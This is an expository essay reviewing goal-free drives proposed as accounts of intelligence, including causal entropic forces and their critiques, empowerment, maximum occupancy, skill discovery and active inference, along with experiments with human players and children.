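The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) made a similar complaint about the tool puzzle in the *New Yorker*. They pointed out that Wissner-Gross had set up the simulation so that the disc representing the ape had the most options once it could touch the disc representing the food. The way the force is calculated helps to explain why freeing the disc raises the score. Path diversity covers every disc, so a trapped disc means fewer possible futures whether or not the large disc can use it, whereas a real ape wants the food because it is hungry.

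Marcus and Davis also thought the examples were handpicked. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting to keep both possibilities open. People who marry deliberately give up options without being irrational. Marcus and Davis argued that the theory would have to define "option" differently in each such case, and that it has no general method for applying the equation to real-world data.

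### The paper and the talk

The journal article presents causal entropic forces as a possible general model of adaptive behaviour. *Model Suggests Link between Intelligence and Entropy*, a physics news story reposted in 2021, says the formulation is not a literal model of how intelligence developed.

In the talk, Wissner-Gross went much further and called the force equation the closest thing he had seen to an E=mc² for intelligence. He asked the audience to imagine aliens who watch the Earth for billions of years and notice that, from about the year 2000, asteroids on a collision course miss. He thinks a theory of intelligence should have the same form as the physical theory the aliens would need to explain this. But creatures that wanted to survive would deflect the asteroids too, so the aliens' observation doesn't favour his equation over a theory that starts from goals.

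He made equally bold claims to journalists. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and said of the software, named Entropica, that it "self-determines what its own objective is". This is true only of objectives for particular tasks. The programmers chose the overall objective, more diverse futures, along with the time horizon and the list of things whose movements counted.

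A video in the talk showed Entropica playing Pong against itself, keeping a social network connected, sending a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal and trading shares. None of these demonstrations is in the journal article. The narrator first said that Entropica earned money trading stocks, but later described a simulated stock that traded within a range, where buying low and selling high is a very good strategy. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the research against Marcus and Davis, but he changed his mind about the publicity after watching the video. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), he found the paper sober and the video "rather over the top". He asked whether the program had really made money and how the tool puzzle would be useful in agriculture.

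### Is the force zero?

A more basic objection is that the equation gives no force for the systems in the paper. Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, proves this for any model that advances in discrete time steps, as a computer simulation does.

Suppose that at each step the new state is the old state, plus a change that depends on the old state, plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution:

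x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t)) + noise.

The function f can be anything. It might describe gravity acting on a pole, for example. Kappen's argument then runs as follows.

1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The entropy of the path is therefore the sum of the entropies of the steps, each averaged over the states the system might be in by then.
2. The entropy of a step depends only on the width of the bell curve. In one dimension it is ½ ln(2πeν), where ν is the variance of the noise. The function f moves the centre of the curve but doesn't change its width.
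3. If the noise is the same in every state, each step contributes the same amount wherever the system is.
4. So the path entropy is the same for every starting state. Its gradient is zero, and so is the force.

If the variance is 1, for example, every step contributes about 1.42 nats of entropy, so a ten-step path has about 14.2 nats whether the pole starts upright or hanging down.

The pole's position has no effect on path entropy. The starting state and the sequence of kicks together determine the whole path, and the possible sequences of kicks are equally varied wherever the pole starts, so path entropy measures the variety of the kicks. By contrast, the entropy of the pole's final angle may well be higher when it starts upright, because an upright pole magnifies tiny disturbances and could end up almost anywhere.

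The same result appears in work on the free energy principle, a theory of how things such as living organisms stay distinct from their surroundings. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that, for a given starting state, only random fluctuations make the path uncertain, so their size determines the path entropy. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) makes the same point and explicitly assumes that the fluctuations have the same size in every state.

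The force in the five-cell corridor wasn't zero because the randomness depended on the state. The particle never tried to move into a wall, so it had one possible move in an end cell and two in any other cell. Now suppose the particle always tries to go left or right with equal probability, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. Every cell then has two equally likely outcomes at each step, so all five have 2 bits and the force disappears.

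According to Kappen, the simulations in the 2013 paper had elastic walls, which particles bounce off without losing energy. A path that bounces is the mirror image of a path that would have gone straight on, so bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. This works because a path records momentum as well as position, which distinguishes a particle that has just bounced from one that hasn't. Absorbing walls, which remove particles from the system, could make path entropy depend on the starting state, but then the behaviour would be entirely a result of the walls.

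Kappen also considers the possibility that the paths leave out some variables. The sum in step 1 would then no longer hold, and a force might appear. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the particle or the pole, and notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention hidden variables as a requirement. They also say that path diversity covers every part of the system, which seems to count against this explanation.

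The other option is to treat time as continuous. Path entropy then has no finite value, because it diverges as the time steps get shorter. One can instead measure how far the distribution of paths departs from that of a reference system with the same noise. This relative entropy does depend on the starting state and might supply a force, but its value also depends on the reference system, which the 2013 paper doesn't specify.

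Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. If Kappen is right, something other than the strict equation must have moved the discs. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, show how this can happen. To calculate causal entropic forces for a crowd of simulated agents, they estimated the volume of possible paths by measuring how widely the positions along each imagined path spread around their average. Obstacles reduce this spread, so the estimate varies from place to place. A program that uses such an estimate steers towards open space, but it isn't maximising path entropy.

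An independent attempt to reproduce the particle-in-a-box result, listed on Ecosyste.ms, did not reliably get the particle to the centre. The programmer attributes this to an error in the code, so the attempt is weak evidence either way.

In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) disputed priority, arguing that the main equations for causal entropic forces were the same as those of a model he had published in 2004, in which independent moving particles form an elastic body. The equations are similar in form, but the probabilities in the 2004 model describe the state a system is in and involve no time horizon, so the model lacks the look-ahead on which the claim about intelligence depends.

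### Make-believe physics and the work of the simulator

Marcus and Davis called the physics "make-believe". An unaided cart can't balance a pole under any physical law. A gas particle in a box moves at random and over time is equally likely to be anywhere, and the particles of a gas can't all gather in the middle. They also knew of no evidence that causal entropic processes affect individual neurons or muscle movements.

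Ball replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, and that this is a good way to learn which features of a phenomenon are essential. Davis told him that the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. A physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about brevity. Both can be right, but Ball's "what if" defence supports only the claim that the force is worth studying, not that intelligent things obey it. In an earlier post, Ball had noted that the researchers "just imposed" the force, though they suggested that natural selection might favour systems that behave as if they were subject to it.

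A better reply is that the equation describes agents that simulate their own futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. This answers the objection about the cart, because a cart with a motor and a computer can balance a pole without breaking any physical law.

But much of the intelligence then lies in the simulator. To find out that swinging back and forth will raise the pole, the cart's computer has to predict how the pole will respond to each push. A program with accurate predictions and enough computing power could raise the pole using many different scores, including one that rewards height. Wissner-Gross and Freer treat the horizon as the agent's ability to anticipate the future, but the horizon only measures how far ahead the agent looks, and the equation has no term for the accuracy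 of the agent's model.

A model of flocking lets us test how much the predictions matter. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), Devereux and Turner simulated discs that move across a flat surface and see one another through a ring of sensors, each of which is dark if other discs block most of its view. At every step, each disc can fly straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It predicts what it would see along each possible route over about the next six steps, assuming the others fly straight, and makes the move that leads to the greatest entropy of future views. With fairly fast discs and moderate turning, this produced tight flocks in which nearly all the discs faced the same way, although no rule required them to align or stay together.

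Devereux and Turner then added random errors to each disc's predictions of where the others would go. Small errors slightly improved the alignment, which was best with errors of about 5 to 7 degrees per step. Devereux and Turner suggest this is because real neighbours don't fly perfectly straight, so a slightly noisy prediction is more accurate. The alignment broke down at about 45 degrees. The discs all had the same objective throughout, so only the quality of their predictions determined whether they formed a flock or a disordered crowd.

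An agent doesn't need to run an explicit simulation every time it acts. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), a neural network learned from simulated flights to imitate agents that do. The simulations were run beforehand, to produce the training data. Birds might similarly have evolved a rule of thumb for flocking, though the network's success doesn't show that they have.

### Crowds, flocks and chains

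The flocking models also avoid Kappen's objection, because they measure the entropy of what an agent would see, and the variety comes from the agent's own possible moves rather than from noise that is the same everywhere. Some other models of groups have kept the causal entropic force, while others have dropped the foresight or reinterpreted the principle.

Hornischer and colleagues applied the causal entropic force to up to 800 agents on a square and varied the average extent of each agent's hypothetical future paths, measured in agent diameters. At 0.8 diameters the agents were scattered at random. At 3.2 they formed short chains, at 5.6 the chains formed a labyrinth, and at 10.8 they enclosed honeycomb-like cells. The patterns began when the hypothetical paths became about as long as the gaps between neighbours, because the agents then started to affect one another's possible futures.

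The "intelligence" in that paper's title comes from a definition. Hornischer and colleagues identify cognitive competence with the ability to maximise the number of hypothetical moves, comparing this to a chess player trying to keep moves available without losing the king. Their simulations show that looking further ahead changes the pattern a crowd forms. The simulations can't show that agents which keep their options open are intelligent, because Hornischer and colleagues define intelligence that way, and it isn't obvious that a crowd forming a labyrinth is behaving intelligently.

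Agents can also form chains without foresight. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated random walkers on a grid. Each walker sensed only the neighbouring squares and moved to a random empty one, but stayed put while touching at least two other walkers. The walkers gathered into long, branching chains. A connected cluster stretched from one side of the grid to the other when walkers filled about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% when they never moved from their random starting squares.

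Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force, although neither of the first two entropy measures he tried could explain it. The stopping rule may be a simpler explanation, since walkers that run into one another tend to get stuck. In either case, a chain-like pattern is poor evidence that the agents are planning ahead.

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, reinterpreted the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance. If we know nothing about which future a group will take, we should treat all its possible futures as equally likely and infer from them what it will probably do now. In their simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. If each agent ends up at a random final option, the whole group goes through the same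 door about 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each agent chose a door by tossing a coin.

Mann and Garnett also derived a rule for an individual who sees what others have chosen. When A agents have picked the first door and B the second, the next agent picks the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). If three have gone one way and one the other, the next follows the majority two times in three. This resembles Weber's law in psychology, which says that responses depend on proportional differences, and they cite evidence that fish and other animals tend to stay together when facing similar choices. But they say that the agents are not trying to maximise entropy. The agreement with animal behaviour therefore supports the rule as a way of predicting groups, but does not directly support the claim that each member wants to keep its options open. Their framework also has no clear way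 to handle members who want different things.

*Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) calls the claim that intelligent agents follow causal entropic forces controversial, but it uses causal entropy to measure how many pathways are open to people in a simple model of a poverty trap. This measure can show that someone is trapped without a theory of how an intelligent person would respond.

Conflicting preferences are the subject of a more recent flocking model. Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, simulated 50 agents that sought varied views over the next four steps. They gave two small groups a preference for flying in different directions, so that these agents chose the move with the highest total of

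ω · (movement in the preferred direction) + (entropy of future views),

where ω is the strength of the preference. When the preference was weak or the preferred directions were close together, the flock stayed whole. As either increased, it broke up, and the agents with preferences left alone or took some of the others with them. An added tendency to align with neighbours held the flock together best at a moderate strength.

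Turley and Turner wanted some agents to head somewhere in particular, and they had to add these preferences as a separate term because the entropy term works the same way for every agent. Wissner-Gross had said in his talk that goals would emerge from a long-term drive to keep options open. Turley and Turner's model can't rule this out, because its horizon is only four steps.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) compares empowerment with future state maximisation, Turner and his colleagues' term for seeking varied future views. Both methods keep an agent's options open but count those options differently, and they produced different group behaviour. Agents that maximised the variety of their future views formed cohesive flocks with a shared heading, while agents that each maximised their own empowerment sorted themselves into bands moving in opposite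 directions.

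## What other goal-free drives have been proposed, and how do they differ?

A robot can enter one of two rooms, each with two buttons. In the first room, either button sends it to one of eight cells at random. In the second, one button sends it to the left-hand cell and the other to the right-hand cell. In the first room, the outcome has an entropy of 3 bits, but the mutual information between button and outcome is zero. In the second, both quantities are 1 bit if the robot presses the buttons equally often. A drive based on the entropy of outcomes, such as the causal entropic force, therefore favours the first room, whereas empowerment favours the second.

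It isn't obvious that empowerment is right. Suppose the robot's next task will be to visit a particular cell. In the first room, it reaches any given cell after eight presses on average. In the second, it can go straight to either of two cells but can never reach the others. Which room is better depends on the task and on how much time the robot has.

### Filling the space of future paths

On the usual view, an animal moves in order to eat. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an animal eats in order to keep moving. Their maximum occupancy principle, which comes from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona, holds that behaviour aims to fill the space of future paths, where a path is a sequence of actions and states. The value of a state s is

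V(s) = the expected sum of γᵗ · [α · H(A|sₜ) + β · H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)] over all future steps t.

- H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t.
- H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen its action, so it measures randomness in the world.
- α and β are the weights on these two entropies. Only their ratio affects behaviour.
- γ is the discount rate.

The agent follows the policy that gives the highest V. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that meets a few conditions. The credit for taking a path must depend only on the path's probability, be larger for rarer paths, change smoothly, and add up from one step to the next. For example, a step with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 makes a path with probability 1/8. The probabilities multiply, and only a logarithm converts them into credits that add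 (1 bit plus 2 bits makes 3 bits).

How this agent ranks the two rooms depends on β. If it presses the buttons equally often, its action entropy is 1 bit in either room. With α = 1 and β = 0, the setting in most of the experiments, both rooms score 1 bit. With β = 1, the random room scores 4 bits and the other room still scores 1. With β = −1, the random room's score falls to −2 bits, so it ranks below the other room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that negative values of β can approximate empowerment, although their principle requires β to be at least zero.

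When β is zero, the score counts actions whether or not they have different effects. If someone added six disconnected buttons to the second room, the robot's action entropy could rise from 1 bit to 3, but its empowerment would stay the same.

### What the simulated agents did

The first test used a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. Every step used up a unit of energy, and an agent with no energy left could never move again. The maximum occupancy agent stored energy and then visited all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went straight to food. An agent with a reward for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, while a random walker starved before it had explored much of the grid.

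In the second test, a simulated mouse shared a grid with a cat that chased it. The mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle, then ran to the food the cat had left unguarded. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A comparison mouse, rewarded for each step it stayed alive, went clockwise up to 90% of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had added enough random actions to the comparison mouse's behaviour that both mice lived equally long on average, so the difference in variety wasn't a side effect of one mouse taking more risks.

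The principle also made a cart swing its pole from side to side, whereas a survival reward made it hold the pole nearly still. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. Empowerment produced much less variety in the same grid of rooms, where an agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

In another experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. This supposedly shows a basic form of altruism, but the pet's position was part of the state that the agent was trying to vary, so the agent could add randomness to that state by opening the fence. It would presumably have done the same for any object that moved at random.

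Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that animals behave more like their agent than like a reward maximiser, whose behaviour should stop varying once it has learned the best response. They cite mice that still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after long training, and male birds whose songs vary more when they sing alone than when they court. These findings count against theories that say practice removes all variation, but noisy neurons or an advantage in being hard to predict would also explain them.

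They go further than the empowerment researchers in proposing that occupying path space is "a major goal of intelligence". This is close to the identity claim, though it allows that intelligence may have other goals.

### Does staying alive count as a goal?

None of these agents received a reward for surviving. They avoided death because a dead agent has only one action, staying put, so its entropy stays at zero.

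The agent's caution depends on how far ahead it looks, as a small example shows. A robot on a ledge can step off, which kills it, or step back into a safe area where it will always have two actions. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0, the safe area is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits, and death is worth 0. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to 2^(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. The weights are therefore 2⁹ = 512 for stepping back and 1 for stepping off, so the robot steps off once in 513 visits on average. With γ = 0.5, the safe area is worth only 2 bits, and the robot steps off one time in three.

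It also depends on what the programmer counts as death. The cart in the dancing experiment "died" if its pole leaned more than 36 degrees or if it hit the edge of the track. Without the rule about the pole, a cart with a fallen pole could still take all five of its actions (a big or small push to either side, or no push), so it would lose nothing by letting the pole drop. Klyubin and colleagues' cart needed no such rule, because a pole that is bound to fall leaves the cart with no control over its angle.

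The score's zero point also affects behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered a variant that scores each choice by how close it comes to an even choice among the available actions. An even choice among nine actions then scores 0, the same as a dead agent's "choice" of its only action. Because dying no longer lowers the score, the best policy is a random walk that makes no attempt to avoid death.

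Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, raises a more physical objection. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, which leads to much higher entropy. An agent that simply maximised entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that the simulated agents obey an unstated constraint to remain agents with actions to choose from. He compares the resulting motive to Schopenhauer's "will to live".

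The objection is strongest when β is positive and the score includes the entropy of the world. With β = 0, the score includes only the entropy of the agent's own choices, and a dead agent makes none. But this brings back the constraint in another form, because someone must decide where the agent ends and the world begins before the agent's choices can be counted separately. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, largely accept the point. They say that survival pressure seems absent from the formula but enters through the treatment of terminal states.

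Maximum occupancy has no task built into it, but its constraint adds a preference for continuing to exist, as the designer defines existing. This preference doesn't account for everything the agents did, because a mouse rewarded for survival lived just as long as the maximum-occupancy mouse and behaved quite differently. But the behaviour that looked most purposeful, such as running to food when low on energy or getting the cat out of the way, served survival. In an open space with no hunger or danger, the same principle produces a random walk. Maximising entropy makes the behaviour varied, but most of its apparent purpose comes from the constraint.

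Kiefer's broader proposal is that all these drives maximise entropy under some constraint. Empowerment fits this description well. The mutual information between actions A and observations O is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A),

which is the variety of the outcomes minus the part of that variety that the agent doesn't control. In the random room this is 3 − 3 = 0 bits, and in the other room it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Here the constraint is control, whereas in maximum occupancy it is survival. Both drives involve entropy, but this shared ingredient doesn't make them interchangeable, as the two rooms show.

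### Learning skills that differ

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent could reliably bring about, but calculating that number doesn't train the agent to produce them. Skill discovery is meant to both measure this range of outcomes and train the agent to reach them. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced an early version in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), and Eysenbach and colleagues developed a widely used one in *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018).

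A skill here is a policy with a label, z. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Pick a label at random.
2. Let the agent act according to the skill with that label.
3. Show a second neural network, the guesser, the states that the agent reaches, and have it estimate the probability q(z|s) of each label.
4. Reward the agent by log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking that label in the first place.
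5. Train the guesser to guess better.

The agent earns a high reward only if its skills lead to recognisably different states. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and states. Researchers use the same bound to approximate empowerment, but with fixed sequences of actions instead of skills. *Variational Intrinsic Control* also adjusts p(z) to maximise this mutual information, so it amounts to a form of empowerment. This form is closed-loop because a skill can respond to what the agent senses along the way.

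In the random room, the guesser can do no better than chance, so every skill's average reward is zero. In the second room, two skills can each get a reward of 1 bit by going to different cells. Training eight skills there would not raise the reward, because the guesser could only narrow eight labels down to four.

DIAYN differs from empowerment in two ways. It keeps p(z) fixed and uniform, because an agent that can adjust p(z) tends to end up practising only a few skills. It also adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions within each skill, the quantity that maximum occupancy adds up over time. DIAYN therefore combines empowerment with maximum occupancy, rewarding varied actions as long as the guesser can still distinguish the skills.

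Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. This is good evidence for the drive claim, but somebody still has to pick out the useful skill. The guesser may also learn to recognise trivial differences, so ten ways of standing still in slightly different places can earn as much reward as ten ways of walking, unless the designer limits the guesser's inputs.

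### Drives that depend on learning

Some goal-free drives depend on what the agent has yet to learn. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, propose one called interactivity. An agent with high interactivity behaves in increasingly complex ways that remain predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is than it would be if the agent stopped learning. Pure noise adds nothing to this score because learning can't make it predictable. A fully mastered routine also adds nothing because the agent has no more to learn from it, so the agent has to keep changing what it does. When they trained neural networks to seek interactivity, standard deep networks struggled to sustain it, while simpler linear ones did better as their size increased.

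This drive comes closer than the others to rewarding the ability to learn, which many people would include in intelligence.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which an agent acts to bring about the observations that it expects or prefers. It isn't strictly goal-free. But its supporters say that curiosity and option-keeping follow from it, so that neither needs a separate drive. The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and favours those with a low value:

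G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + the average of H[P(o|s)].

- π is a plan, or sequence of actions.
- Q(o|π) gives the probabilities of the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan.
- P(o) gives the probabilities that stand for its preferences. An observation it wants has a high probability.
- D is the average of log(Q/P), which measures how far the predictions depart from the preferences. This term is called risk.
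- H[P(o|s)] is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state s. This term is called ambiguity.

Suppose the robot can see the number of the cell it is in. The random room has cells 1 to 8, and the other has only cells 1 and 2. If the robot has no preference among the eight numbers, P(o) is 1/8 for each. Ambiguity is zero in both rooms because the robot can read the number. In the random room, its predictions match its preferences exactly, so the risk is also zero. In the other room, going to cell 1 for certain has a risk of 3 bits. The robot should therefore enter the random room, as if it were maximising the entropy of outcomes. If it strongly prefers cell 1, the ranking reverses.

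An agent without preferences has a flat P(o), which makes predictable plans look risky. It therefore doesn't meet the condition in a claim Kiefer quotes from earlier work, that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. Kiefer also notes that preferences can greatly change behaviour, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open.

He also complained that the agents in the maximum occupancy experiments could see everything, so the ambiguity term had no effect and the comparison with active inference was uneven. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote have since compared the drives in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, where the agent can't tell from a distance whether either source contains food. They gave the active inference agent equal preferences for all states except starvation, which it strongly disfavoured.

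The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the corners, while the active inference agent usually settled near one of them. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strictly the active inference agent follows its best plan. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. Stricter settings made the active inference agent live longer but roam less. The result favours maximum occupancy for producing varied behaviour at a given lifespan, but the experiment does not show that making more trips is more intelligent. The test was less fair to empowerment, because the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead in a grid where the corners are eight steps apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that looking ten steps ahead would have taken far more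 computing.

### Empowerment as a measure of agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to describe how much agency an AI system has. They define agency as the capacity to act on beliefs and desires in a rational way that an observer can explain. Their example is a simulated T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm once it has entered.

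Before the agent moves, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. It has three actions, but left and right have the same predicted result, an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one. After visiting the cue, the agent knows what each action will bring, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm first, its empowerment falls to zero.

Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead, so it couldn't work out that the cue would help it find the cheese later. Active inference still favours the cue, because seeing it resolves 1 bit of uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues conclude that empowerment "need not be added as an explicit objective", since an agent that minimises free energy gains empowerment by exploring.

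The maze supports this only up to a point. After seeing the cue, the agent goes to the cheese, which is in a trap, and its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat. The active inference agent gained empowerment when information was useful and gave it up when it had something better to do, which seems sensible but isn't the same as maximising empowerment. Wilson and colleagues also had to build a simplified maze, because in a standard software version the agent observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

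Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes that an agent could choose any action, from actual empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. In an example from Daniel Polani, a co-author of the paper and one of the originators of empowerment, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere, but wanting to score leaves only one real option. Similarly, an agent that loves cheese always has zero actual empowerment. They therefore use potential empowerment, calculated from the agent's own beliefs.

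They also suggest that designers will have to govern high-agency AI systems by shaping the systems' preferences, because external restrictions will stop working. The maze experiment gives this claim little support because it didn't test any form of governance.

### Empowerment per joule

A robot with a huge motor may have more empowerment than an insect but use millions of times more energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures that take energy into account. One is the amount of structure about its environment that an agent learns per joule. The other is empowerment per joule:

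η = the largest value of I(A; O) / E[c(A)] over all choices of p(a),

where c(a) is the energy cost of the action sequence a, and E[c(A)] is the average cost.

Suppose a robot can wait, which uses 1 joule, or move, which uses 3, and it can tell the results apart. Its ordinary empowerment is 1 bit, which it achieves by choosing each action half the time. This uses 2 joules on average, giving 0.5 bits per joule. Moving only 32% of the time raises this to 0.55 bits per joule, with 0.90 bits for an average of 1.64 joules.

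If the designer leaves out the 1 joule that keeps the electronics running, waiting counts as using no energy and moving as using 2 joules. A robot that moves 1% of the time then gets about 4 bits per joule, and one that moves 0.1% of the time gets 5.7. The score rises without limit as the robot moves less. Takahashi and Hayashi warn against treating actions as if they used no energy. They recommend counting all the energy the system uses and reporting how empowerment changes with the energy budget, since a single ratio can mislead.

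The paper aims to provide a reproducible efficiency report "rather than a universal intelligence score". This limited aim is appropriate because empowerment per joule, like ordinary empowerment, doesn't depend on how well the controller uses the body. The empowerment measure still needs a worked test, since the paper's numerical example covers only the learning measure, for which two language models of different sizes give about 0.1 bits per extra joule of training.

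### The drives compared

| Proposal | What it maximises | Does noise count as an option? | What the designer must choose | What its authors offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Channel capacity from actions to later readings | No | Actions, sensor, horizon | A drive and a measure |
| Causal entropic force | Entropy of future paths | Yes, where some places are noisier than others | Horizon, strength, which movements count | A model of adaptive behaviour in the paper, a definition of intelligence in the talk |
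| Maximum occupancy | Discounted entropy of future actions and states | Only if β is above zero | β, discount rate, list of actions, what counts as death | A theory of behaviour that names occupancy as a major goal of intelligence |
| Skill discovery | Mutual information between skills and the states they reach | No | Number of skills, what the guesser sees | A drive for learning |
| Interactivity | Complexity of behaviour that learning makes predictable | No | Learning method, how to measure prediction error | A drive and a test of continual learning |
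| Active inference | Low risk and low ambiguity | Sometimes, depending on preferences | Preferences, model of the world | A theory of action, which Wilson and colleagues combine with a measure of agency |
| Empowerment per joule | Channel capacity per unit of energy | No | Energy accounting, sensor resolution, horizon | A measure of efficiency |

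## Does keeping options open pick out intelligent behaviour?

If intelligence is defined as keeping options open, then everything that keeps its options open should be intelligent, and nothing else should be. A few odd exceptions would be tolerable, but the definition should hold in ordinary cases.

Keeping options open doesn't imply intelligence if it's enough to be in an open position. Suppose the robot's computer breaks, and the robot rolls down a gently sloping floor to the middle tile of its room and stays there. Its two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits, the same as if it had worked out where to go, because the score depends only on what its motors and sensors could do. Similarly, someone who inherits a fortune gains many options without becoming more intelligent.

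A better version would call an agent intelligent if it finds open positions in many different surroundings. The broken robot fails this test because it rolls to the lowest tile of any room, even if that tile is cramped. But this version keeps most of Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about success across a wide range of environments, and only replaces rewards with options. A robot that sought out the most cramped tile in every room would need the same skill at mapping and planning, yet it would score very badly. The test detects intelligence mainly by using a wide range of environments, and keeping options open is only one of the goals an intelligent agent might pursue.

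Defenders can reply that they are the thing intelligent agents do in fact pursue, which is something experiments can test.

### A game of combining elements

The largest study of people is *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023). It analysed about 4.7 million combinations tried by 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. A pair that works, such as water and fire, adds a new element (steam) to a permanent inventory. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The average player made 158 attempts and ended up with 51 elements, while nine players found all 720.

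Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one. This measure counts options one combination ahead, which is simpler than channel capacity. Players don't know the recipes in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict from the elements' names whether a pair would work and what it would make. A pair scored highly if it was likely to work and to produce an element with high empowerment. The rival model, uncertainty-guided exploration, predicts that players prefer elements they have rarely used.

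To compare the models, Brändle and colleagues set each pair a player chose against a random pair the same player could have chosen, and tested which scores distinguished chosen pairs from random ones. A mixture of empowerment (coefficient 0.38) and uncertainty (0.22) did best. The empowerment coefficient means that one extra unit of empowerment multiplies the odds that a pair was the real choice by about 1.46. Players were also more likely to keep playing after recently making empowering elements.

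Some of this effect comes from a preference for pairs that work, because a pair that produces nothing has no empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful pairs, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08, which multiplies the odds by 1.08. The earlier figure uses a different version of the score, so the comparison is rough, but the preference for elements that lead to many others, over ones that can simply be made, looks real and fairly small. Recency had a stronger influence, with a coefficient of 1.76, partly because the game leaves recently used elements in the play area.

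A follow-up experiment tested whether the effect depends on knowledge. In a smaller game, 97 people combined elements with ordinary names and pictures, while 98 others used the same recipes with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and slightly below zero in the second. People can seek options only if they can guess where the options are, so they need a good model of the world, as the cart and the flocks did.

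The game is a poor test of the identity claim for two reasons. First, elements stay in the inventory for ever, so no move closes an option and players never have to choose between keeping options and using them. Second, someone who only wanted to collect all 720 elements would also prefer "human" to "alien", so the study can't distinguish people who value options for their own sake from people who value them as a means to a bigger collection.

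### Control at work and at play

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of stars. One always produced the same size. Another had large, medium and small slots, and each slot produced a star of its own size. The last produced random sizes. Only the machine with matching slots offers both variety and control, so it has the highest empowerment.

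When asked which machine they would keep "to make new things" for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the one with matching slots. For play, 59% of adults and 31% of children chose it, and both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for work. The children's 31% is about what guessing among three machines would produce.

This pattern fits poorly with the idea that empowerment is a default drive. If people seek empowerment when they have no particular goal, the preference should be strongest in play, but it was strongest when they had a task. Children may have found the random machine more fun because they couldn't predict it, which would fit a drive for novelty better than a drive for control.

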